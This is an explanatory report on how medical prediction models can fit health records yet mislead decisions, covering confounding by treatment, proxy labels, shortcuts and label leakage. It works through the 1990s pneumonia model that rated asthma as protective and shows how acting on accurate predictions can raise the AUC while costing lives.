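# Dangerous errors in medical AI from misleading patterns and wrong measures of health

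## How a model can fit medical records and still misjudge patients

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns information about a patient into a risk estimate, a reading of an image or a piece of advice. Much of it consists of prediction models, which are formulas or programs that take facts about a patient and return the probability of an outcome. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a set of reporting rules for studies of such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that something will happen later. Their main use is to help with decisions, such as whether to refer a patient for tests or start a drug.

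Doctors and patients come across medical AI in several forms. Some models are risk scores, such as EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture from weak bones. Others run inside a hospital's record system and alert staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate. Image-reading programs process X-rays, scans and photographs of skin. Chatbots write answers using large language models (LLMs), which developers train on text. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, also describe "agents", which carry out several steps in a row, such as retrieving evidence and selecting tests.

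Developers build most medical AI systems from records of past care. A model can match those records closely and still mislead the people who act on its output.

### How developers train and test a model

Researchers in New Zealand built a heart-disease model called PREDICT from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people. The model's inputs, called features, included whether the person smoked, their blood pressure, their cholesterol ratio, and whether they took blood-pressure drugs. Each record also supplied a label, the outcome the model has to predict, which was whether the person developed cardiovascular disease within five years. Training adjusts the numbers in the model's formula, called weights, until its predictions come as close as possible to the labels. If smokers in the records developed the disease more often, the weight on smoking goes up, and this doesn't require knowing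 why smoking and the disease go together. The trained model can then estimate a new patient's probability of developing the disease within five years. For a woman who smokes, takes blood-pressure drugs, and has a systolic pressure of 120 and a cholesterol ratio of 1.1, PREDICT returns 11%.

Researchers mostly test such models with two measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies both to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients who joined their studies between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 other women, 434 of whom turned out to have cancer. Testing a model on patients from a place or period not used in training is called external validation.

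The first measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), on which ADNEX scored 0.91. This means that if one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are picked at random, the model gives the higher probability to the woman with cancer 91% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The second measure, calibration, is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred patients a 30% risk each, about thirty of them should have the event. ADNEX did less well on this measure. Its probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, 23% more than predicted.

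A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the ranking would not change, but the predicted risks would be too low to support advanced surgery even for women at extreme risk. Good results on both measures still don't show whether a model should guide decisions about surgery. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, ADNEX put 414 women with cancer and 164 women with benign tumours in the high-risk group, and it missed 20 cancers. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much surgery helps the women with cancer and harms those with benign tumours. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the step from "good discrimination and calibration" to "our model can aid decisions about surgery".

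### Records describe the care that patients received

If the woman with the 11% risk is entered as no longer taking blood-pressure drugs, with nothing else changed, PREDICT returns 8%. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The risks of risk assessment* to show that an accurate description can be bad advice. People on the drugs did develop more heart disease than otherwise similar people who were not on them, but it would be dangerous for her to stop taking the tablets for that reason. The most likely explanation for the difference is that some patients had earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. Those episodes led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the risk of heart disease.

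Medical records show what happened to similar patients under the care they received, but choosing a treatment requires knowing what would happen if that care changed.

Leaving treatment out of the model does not solve the problem. QRISK3, a score that British family doctors use when they consider prescribing statins, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers ignored the statins that people began to take during those years. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people later took statins, so the score already includes some of the benefit of the drug that the doctor is considering withholding. Van Geloven and colleagues call this a risk "under current care". It is suitable for planning services or telling a patient what to expect, but it does not estimate the risk without treatment.

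*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) points out that a larger dataset or a more flexible algorithm improves the answer to the first question but not the second. To answer the second, researchers need either a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, or records of every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They can argue that a set of records meets that condition, but they can rarely prove it.

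### Every label is a stand-in

Hospital databases have no column for wellbeing, so developers train models on things that are recorded, such as deaths, costs or billing codes. Chatbots are trained partly on people's ratings of sample answers, and a rater can judge whether an answer is clear and sounds right without learning what happened to a patient who followed it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for using a substitute. Sometimes nobody can observe the thing that matters. In other cases it could be measured, for example through a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs, but practical barriers prevent this.

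Errors can therefore come from the label as well as the input features, and a developer who checks only the features will miss those from the label.

### Four routes to error

**Confounding by treatment** occurs when a group's outcomes look good because doctors treated that group more intensively. In the standard example, a 1990s project, asthma appeared to protect patients with pneumonia because those with asthma got more aggressive care. The reverse occurs in PREDICT, where the treated group looks worse because doctors had reason to treat it.

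A **proxy label** is one that developers use in place of what matters, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of how ill the patient is. Even a recorded diagnosis is a proxy. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how poor a proxy it can be among 186,449 people in UK Biobank, a research project that tested all volunteers' blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw any need. No diagnosis or treatment was on record for 19% of people with blood results in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anaemia range. The researchers then trained models on the same features but different labels, and used each model to choose which tenth of the undiagnosed people to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on the blood results.

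The 62% warrants caution because one abnormal result does not make a diagnosis. When UK Biobank retested some of the people with anaemia-range values who still had no diagnosis, only 26% remained in that range. The comparison between models also favours those trained on blood results, since the models were judged against blood results. But if the aim is to find people with abnormal blood, a diagnosis code is a worse training target than a blood result, because it also reflects who gets tested and whose condition a doctor writes down.

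In the study, the main anaemia model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low. A developer who tested the models against diagnosis codes would have seen a good score and chosen the wrong model. Test data usually carry the same flawed label as the training data, which helps to explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from a badly measured proxy harder to detect than other kinds.

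A **shortcut** is an easy cue that a model uses in place of signs of disease. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) mentions skin-cancer models that relied on the ruler lying beside the lesion in the photograph. Training rewards a model only for matching the label, so the model tends to learn a cue that is simpler or less noisy than the disease, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains. The usual test, which splits one collection of photographs at random into a training half and a test half, does not expose the shortcut because the rulers appear in both halves.

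**Label leakage** occurs when a model's inputs contain traces of what the model is meant to predict, such as a diagnosis or treatment. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced it deliberately in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Using MIMIC-IV, a public database of admissions to a large American hospital, they predicted death in hospital from billing codes alone. They reached an AUC of about 0.97, better than published models with far more information. Among the strongest codes were cardiac arrest, brain death and "encounter for palliative care". Hospitals finalise these codes after the patient has left or died, so they would not have been available when a doctor needed the prediction. The team also reviewed 92 published studies that used this database or its predecessor to predict events within a single admission. Of these, 37 used such codes, although the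 documentation of both databases warns against it. Nobody knows how common the mistake is with private hospital data.

Leakage can be subtler than a code for brain death. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis model whose inputs include the antibiotics that a doctor has started for sepsis. That input may well be available in real time, but the resulting alert adds little because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

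### Which of these are spurious correlations

People often call all four "spurious correlations". This is loosely correct, because each can produce a pattern that holds in the data but misleads when somebody bases a decision on it or the setting changes. Statisticians use the term more narrowly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the strict definition as a non-causal relationship that arises from coincidence or from a third factor that influences both variables.

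The ruler is a spurious cue, since removing it from the photograph would not change the tumour. The link between blood-pressure drugs and heart disease is also spurious. Asthma in pneumonia patients is harder to classify. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, use the standard term and call the hospital's treatment policy a confounder, but the data also reflect a real causal chain in which asthma prompted intensive care and intensive care saved lives. The spurious part is the inference that asthma itself protects the patient.

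A proxy label is a different kind of fault. The features may predict cost for sound causal reasons, and the model may predict it very well, but cost is the wrong target. Leakage could technically count as spurious, since the patient's condition leads to both the palliative-care code and the death, but its real defect is timing.

Confounding by treatment is also partly a problem of predicting the wrong target. Death is a sensible thing to predict in pneumonia, but the records contain deaths under the treatment patients received, and a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know about deaths at home. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that developers can look for a better label where cost stands in for illness, but that doing so cannot completely solve the problem where the label is already the right kind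 of thing and only the circumstances are wrong.

The four errors above differ from plain inaccuracy because they can leave a model's score unchanged or even raise it. An inaccurate model's outputs don't match the records, and a test on new patients will show this. The four errors also differ from the invented facts for which chatbots are notorious. Baydili and colleagues note that fluent answers may contain unsupported or incorrect statements, and a reader can in principle look up a made-up dose or study. But a fact-checker could pass an answer that tells someone with a dangerous kind of chest pain to book an appointment next week, because every factual sentence in it might be true. The fault is under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs.

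### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these errors in very different ways, which do not all answer the same question. Inspecting the inside of a model, where its form allows that, can reveal a pattern like the asthma one before anyone acts on it, but not how many patients it would have hurt. Theory can establish that an accurate model may do harm and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in hospitals. Laboratory experiments provide the cleanest evidence of cause and effect inside a model, because researchers add or remove a cue and see whether the predictions change, though they do this on data they choose themselves.

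Audits of algorithms that hospitals already use can measure the size of an error across thousands of real patients, but auditors who work from records often have to infer its effect on patients' health. Tests of chatbots on written cases measure the quality of advice when the question is neatly written, but they don't show what a frightened person would type or do next. Experiments on human oversight address part of this gap by showing doctors or patients a wrong output and counting how many follow it.

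Incident reports and trials give the most direct evidence of what happens to patients. Incident reports depend on somebody noticing the error, which is a serious weakness because a patient whom a model wrongly rated as low risk may look like any other patient who got worse. To measure a model's effect on care, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians get access to the model and then compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are slow and expensive, and because they measure average effects, a good overall result can hide harm to a small group. Hospitals and regulators also keep records of their own checks, which show which tests were run before and after a model went into use, and whether any of them could have caught the kinds of error described above.

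## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

The asthma finding came from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which the University of Pittsburgh ran in the 1990s. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 admissions to American hospitals in 1987, and the project's doctors believed that some of those patients could safely have been treated at home with antibiotics. They wanted a model that would estimate each arriving patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit only those at high risk.

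Most people know the episode from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which used it to motivate a new method. Rich Caruana had been a member of the original project. That project's own papers are less well known, and they differ from the 2015 account in several places.

### The data and the competing models

Two of those papers, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) and *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The label was death in hospital, and 1,542 of the patients (10.86%) died there. Cooper and colleagues used 46 features, including age, history of asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings.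 They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

All of these patients were treated in hospital, so the records contained nothing about what happens to people treated at home. Both teams knew this was a problem. Eighteen years before the asthma story became famous, Cooper and colleagues stated in print the assumption they needed, that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. This assumption probably fails for asthma. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but Cooper's team ruled that out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

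The 1997 study compared eight methods. One was logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature. Another was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of intermediate calculations, making it hard to see what it has learned. A third was a rule learner, which produces statements such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict survival". For each method, the study measured what share of the patients predicted to survive had died. Among the 30% of patients each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, and the methods' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

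Giving up the neural nets would have sacrificed less accuracy than the usual account suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that the nets beat logistic regression by only about 0.02 in AUC on these records, but by 0.86 to 0.77 on a second dataset. Those last two figures match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which studied 2,287 patients, some treated at home and some in hospital, and tested its models on 686 of them. The best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half the training data, and the researchers suggest that the way they chose its features may have harmed the final version. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

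### What the rule learner found

In a conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalled that the rule learner had produced an odd rule that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The computer scientists took it to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia as emergencies, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

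That explanation is uncertain. In the 2015 version, asthmatics "usually" went directly to intensive care. In the 2017 version, the doctors thought that hospitals probably admitted them at once, "possibly even" to intensive care, and that people with asthma also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Neither version gives the number of asthmatics who went to intensive care.

All 14,199 patients were already in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain why the asthmatics among them died less often. Intensive care or earlier arrival could explain it. Doctors may also have admitted asthmatics with pneumonia so mild that they would have sent other patients home. Sending the asthmatics home would be deadly if intensive care had saved them, but less dangerous than the story implies if they simply had milder pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics have "much higher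 risk" if not hospitalised, but they give no figure. The doctors' explanation is plausible and was the safe one to act on, but it was based on judgement rather than measurement.

The project never used the neural network on patients, and nobody is known to have come to harm, though people often retell the episode as one in which a network told doctors to send asthmatics home. The asthma rule came from the rule learner, and the claim that the networks had learned it too was an inference. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks "certainly" had, but in slides for another talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) wrote "probably". The inference is reasonable because the networks had the same records and asthma was one of their inputs, but nobody demonstrated it.

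Logistic regression, the simple and readable alternative, also learned that asthma lowered risk. Its readability only allowed somebody to see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

The 1995 and 1997 papers both list asthma as an input, but neither mentions the rule, so the story of its discovery depends on a participant's later recollection. The pattern itself is better supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they reanalysed the 14,199 records.

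According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have repaired the networks, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about faults they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues may be referring to the work behind *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997), which sorts patients into five risk classes. Michael Fine belonged to the project, and his rule also came from data on 14,199 inpatients.

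The project remained interested in neural networks. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, reported a different obstacle to using them, saying that electronic health records did not yet hold the data their best network needed. The researchers estimated that following its recommendations would cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save the United States almost $1.5 billion a year. The estimate relied on the same assumption as before. Of the 394 test patients for whom the network recommended home treatment, 132 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not know how those patients would have fared at home.

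This later study improved the label by counting a "dire outcome" if the patient died within 30 days, had a severe complication, or went into intensive care with respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care would count as a survivor under the old label but as a dire outcome under the new one. The new label would still miss a patient who avoided getting that ill because of early treatment.

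### An example with invented numbers

As an example with invented numbers, suppose hospitals treat 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care and 5% of them die. If the same patients had gone home, 20% would have died. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 11% die.

A model trained on the hospitals' records predicts a 5% risk of death for the asthmatics, which matches their past death rate. The hospitals then start sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%. The next 1,000 asthmatics go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

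Now suppose that somebody deletes the effect of asthma from the model, so that asthmatics get about the same predicted risk as everyone else.

| | Model as trained | Asthma effect deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk for asthmatics | 5% | about 11% |
| Predicted deaths in the old records, where 50 died | 50 | about 110 |
| Decision under the 8% rule | Home | Hospital |
| Deaths among the next 1,000 asthmatics | 200 | 50 |

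The edited model saves 150 lives but scores worse on the old records. A developer who compared the two models on held-out patients would therefore pick the dangerous one. Caruana makes the same point about the real data in his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, noting that a model scores better on the test set when its predictions follow these misleading patterns.

The example simplifies the real project in two ways. The doctors wanted a much stricter cut-off, with about 1% of the "low risk" group dying. Ambrosino and colleagues found a set of rules that met this standard and put 35% of test patients in the low-risk group. Asthma was also only one of dozens of features, so wrongly treating it as protective would have changed the decision only for asthmatic patients already near the cut-off.

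### How to read and edit an additive model

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model, a type of model that statisticians developed in the 1980s. Logistic regression gives a feature such as age a single weight, so each extra year has to change the risk score by the same amount. An additive model gives each feature a curve of its own:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

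The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, where p is the probability of death. β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each f is a "term", which takes the value of one feature, such as the patient's age, and returns a number of points to add or subtract. The last part covers pairs of features that matter in combination. For example, cancer adds more risk in young patients than in old ones.

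The program builds each curve out of many small decision trees. Once it has the best single-feature curves, it searches for pairs of features that reduce the remaining error. The pneumonia model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought it to 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data to get error bars for every curve.

The program centres each curve by shifting it so that its average across the training patients is zero. Values above zero then mean higher risk than average, and values below zero mean lower. Centring also lets an editor remove a term without raising or lowering everyone's predictions.

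Each single-feature term is plotted as a graph with the feature on the horizontal axis and risk points on the vertical axis. A term for a pair of features is plotted as a heat map. The age curve is flat at about −0.25 until age 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches about +0.35 at 86. Asthma has only two values, and its graph shows lower risk for "yes" than for "no".

To score a patient, the program reads one number off each graph, adds them to the baseline and converts the total into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a 10% risk to about 23%.

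A person can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph, so that asthma adds nothing to anyone's predicted risk, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The other 55 terms stay the same, and nobody has to retrain the model.

The additive model was no less accurate for being readable. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The last two methods combine large numbers of decision trees and are hard to read. The researchers say the differences are small, but even a tie undermines the main excuse for using unreadable models, which is that they are more accurate. *InterpretML* (2019) offered a free version of the method called the "explainable boosting machine", which much of the later medical work uses.

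### The other suspicious terms

As with asthma, the graphs showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and said that both terms should be removed from the model if further investigation confirmed it. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner of the 1990s was also readable, but it had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the project's researchers had not known about these patterns.

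Some graphs exposed quirks in the data. The heart rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. The database recorded normal values as zero, which Caruana and colleagues call a surprising discovery. Cooper and colleagues had already explained this in a note to a table in 1997, adding that missing values were also recorded as zero and could not be distinguished from normal ones.

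That note also affects how to read the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Patients with a zero had a lower risk. The 2015 paper suggests this is because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, but the zeros could equally mean that many of those patients were tested and had normal results. If a zero means "not tested", the model also assigns a lower risk to someone whose doctor was too busy to order the test.

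The age curve dropped after 100, as if a patient of 105 were safer than one of 95. Caruana and colleagues attributed this to the small number of very old patients. The curve also jumped at 67, which they thought might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and at 86, where they wondered whether doctors treat people over 85 differently. The graphs could not show whether these explanations were right.

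### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

Caruana argues that whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths and costs should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics will continue to get intensive care and survive. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care should not rely on the term, and nothing in the model shows that this use is dangerous.

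This seems correct, and it limits what people can learn from reading a model. A reader who asks whether the asthma graph is true will conclude, as the project's doctors did, that it probably is. The reader also has to ask what would happen to these patients if the hospital acted on the prediction, and answering that requires knowing how hospitals treat asthma, which the graph doesn't show.

One proposal is to predict a patient's future treatment alongside the risk of a bad outcome. Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, trained a model to do this on intensive care records. A doctor who saw a low risk of death next to a high probability of aggressive treatment could work out that the low risk depends on the treatment. The pattern would remain in the model, but the doctor could see the assumption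 behind it. This would have worked for asthma only if the records showed which patients went to intensive care.

Editing is also difficult because nobody knows what the right curve looks like. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets people reshape the curves on screen. They used it with a physician on the same pneumonia model and set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this edit conservative and accept that asthma perhaps ought to raise the risk. The correct value is the effect of asthma on people treated at home, and the data contain no such people.

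Zero is therefore a guess at asthma's effect, and it can be too low. In the invented example, a young asthmatic's other features give her a risk of 6%. With the asthma term deleted, her predicted risk stays at 6%, below the 8% cut-off, and she goes home. Deleting the term stops the model from lowering her risk because of her asthma, but doesn't raise it as her asthma warrants.

### What remains after an edit

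Caruana advises strongly against leaving asthma out of the training data as an alternative to editing the model. Other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, overlap with asthma, and if asthma is missing the program will use them to recover some of the same pattern. The false protective effect would then be spread thinly over several curves, where nobody would recognise it. He recommends keeping every suspicious feature in, letting the model become "as biased as it can be", and then deleting the terms that went wrong.

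Deleting the asthma graph doesn't quite remove everything the model attributes to asthma. One of the 46 features is a count of the patient's other diseases, and the 1997 list of features shows that asthma is one of the ten conditions counted. Every asthmatic therefore gets points from two graphs. The remaining effect of asthma is harmless, because a higher count mostly raises the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease is more worrying. If doctors recorded both conditions for the same patient, deleting only the asthma graph would leave the false protective effect of chronic lung disease in that patient's score.

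A feature's curve shows what the feature adds when all the other terms are in the model, which may differ from its overall effect. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) makes this point about additive models in general. Part of a feature's effect can also move from its own graph into one it shares with another feature without changing the model's predictions, as Caruana explained in his slides. The fitting program is designed to keep effects in the single-feature graphs, but more than one set of graphs can still give the same predictions.

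When a user selects part of a curve, GAM Changer lists the other features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. Wang and colleagues used this when they removed the drop in risk after age 100. The edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, and the display showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. But the program can't determine whether an edit is wise, and its creators warn that people could use it to introduce harmful bias.

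Seven data scientists who tried the program disagreed about when to use it. Given a model of loan repayment, five thought that a dip in the score for people with very little debt made sense. Two of those five removed it anyway, for different reasons, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The volunteers were few and most did not work in medicine, but doctors who edit a pneumonia model have no better rules for deciding what to change.

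### Who would notice

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A term that is right in direction but wrong in size would be much harder to catch. Suppose prompt treatment hides half the danger of heart failure. The curve would still show that heart failure raises the risk, so a doctor would accept it, but the model would underestimate the risk for every patient with heart failure who was sent home.

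A model's size can also make such errors hard to find. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, and it matched boosted trees with an AUC of 0.783. The researchers did not try to read every term. They looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's predicted risk. This can explain an individual prediction, but it would not reveal an unsuspected term like the one for asthma, which lowers the predicted risk and would therefore be at the bottom of the list.

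Developers can first shrink the model to make it easier to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) shows how to cut a large additive model down to 19 terms, few enough for a doctor to read quickly. The fitting method also affects whether a reader can spot problems in the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several kinds of additive model on intensive care data in which someone had filled in missing blood-oxygen values with the average, 332. Curves built from decision trees showed an anomaly at that value, but smoother curves did not.

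Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) at the University Hospital Münster came closest to testing the whole approach. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* used 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Starting with 1,423 features, the computer chose the 80 most important terms. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem, then reviewed each term and removed those they judged unsafe or implausible. The final model used 67 features. Its AUC was 0.680, against 0.681 for the 80-term version, and it performed about as well as boosted trees.

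This is good evidence that doctors can read a model of that size, that they will object to some of its terms, and that removing those terms barely hurts its performance. But it doesn't show that they found the right ones, because nobody knew beforehand which terms were faulty. The team therefore couldn't count the faulty terms it missed or the sound ones it removed. A stricter test would plant known faults in the data and count how many the doctors caught. Whether explanations help clinicians with individual patients is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments.

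Such inspections are also rare. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies of explainable AI for health records, in which only nine used models that were readable in themselves and only three reported that human experts had confirmed the results. Newer work includes both readable and less readable models. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (2025) uses readable rules, the form in which researchers first noticed the asthma pattern. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses boosted trees, with a second program that estimates afterwards how much each feature contributed to a prediction. This less readable method does not predict especially well, with an AUC of 0.696.

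There is a strong case for using readable models when the data are a table of a few dozen features. They lose little or no accuracy, and they have exposed faults that would have improved a model's score on held-out patients. But they are poorly suited to X-rays or free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. Even with a table, they only help with faults that are visible in a curve of predicted risk against a feature.

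A model's risk curves do not reveal faults in its label. Wang and colleagues also edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on 26,564 children. The physician on the team found a dip in risk at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work, and flattened it so that the model would not miss sick children. This was a sensible repair, but the label recorded whether a child had *received* treatment for sepsis. A child with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat therefore counted as healthy in the data, and editing the temperature curve could not reveal the mistake.

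## Why an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision

A doctor could examine every curve in a model, find nothing odd, confirm that the label is sound, and still harm patients by acting on the predictions. The model describes what happened under past treatment decisions, but a hospital that uses it to choose whom to treat has changed how those decisions are made. The usual accuracy checks would sometimes reveal the harm, but *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in other cases they would make the model look better than before.

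### A rule that costs lives and raises the AUC

In the main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the hospital to use less of it, and the hospital decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped and still gives it to patients it doesn't help.

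The paper gives no figures for this case, so these are invented. Of 1,000 patients, half have fast-growing tumours. Radiotherapy raises the share of these patients who live for six months from 20% to 40%. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% live that long with or without it.

| | Treat everyone (before the model) | Treat only slow-growing tumours (with the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
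| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 55% | 45% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The new rule causes 100 more deaths within six months, yet the AUC goes up. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of the dead who were in the group with the worse one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show this in an appendix. Before the change, 350 of the 550 survivors had slow-growing tumours (64%) and 300 of the 450 dead had fast-growing ones (67%), which gives an AUC of about 0.65. Afterwards the shares are 350 of 450 (78%) and 400 of 550 (73%), and the AUC is about 0.75. Anyone who checked the AUC after launch would conclude that the model was doing well.

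Some doctors already use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they consider treatment futile. That may be the right decision for many of those patients, but doctors can't tell this from the score, because a patient who is likely to do poorly with treatment might do much worse without it.

### When the AUC rises and when it falls

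The general result concerns a treatment T, an outcome Y and a feature X, each of which is either 0 or 1. The model f gives the probability that Y = 1 for each value of X. A policy π is a rule for whom to treat. The old policy, π₀, was the same for everybody: treat all patients or treat none. The new one, π_f, is a "policy informed by" the model, which treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold λ:

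π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

Y = 1 can stand for a good outcome, such as being alive after six months, or a bad one, such as a heart attack. Y₁ is the outcome a patient would have with treatment, and Y₀ is the outcome without it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it, so that AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀), where π₀ is the old policy and π_f is the new one. They call it *harmful* for a group if that group does worse under the new policy than under the old. When Y = 1 is the good outcome, this means p_f(Y = 1 | x) < p₀(Y = 1 | x). Their use of "self-fulfilling" is unusual. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives the more familiar definition, a prediction that people find credible enough to act on and that comes true because of how they acted. Under the AUC definition, a model can be self-fulfilling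 and have only good effects.

The theorem assumes that the old policy treated all patients the same way, that the new one does not, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one of the two groups. The AUC rises if this change pushes the groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together.

The first proposition is that if treatment never makes Y = 1 less likely in either group, the model is always self-fulfilling. The new policy treats the group that already had the higher predicted chance of Y = 1. Either that group has just gained the treatment or the other group has just lost it, so the gap between them widens or stays the same. If treatment makes Y = 1 less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and the model is never self-fulfilling.

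The second proposition gives the conditions for harm. When Y = 1 is good, a group suffers in exactly two situations:

- the new policy takes away a treatment that helped: π₀(x) = 1, π_f(x) = 0 and p(Y₁ = 1 | x) > p(Y₀ = 1 | x);
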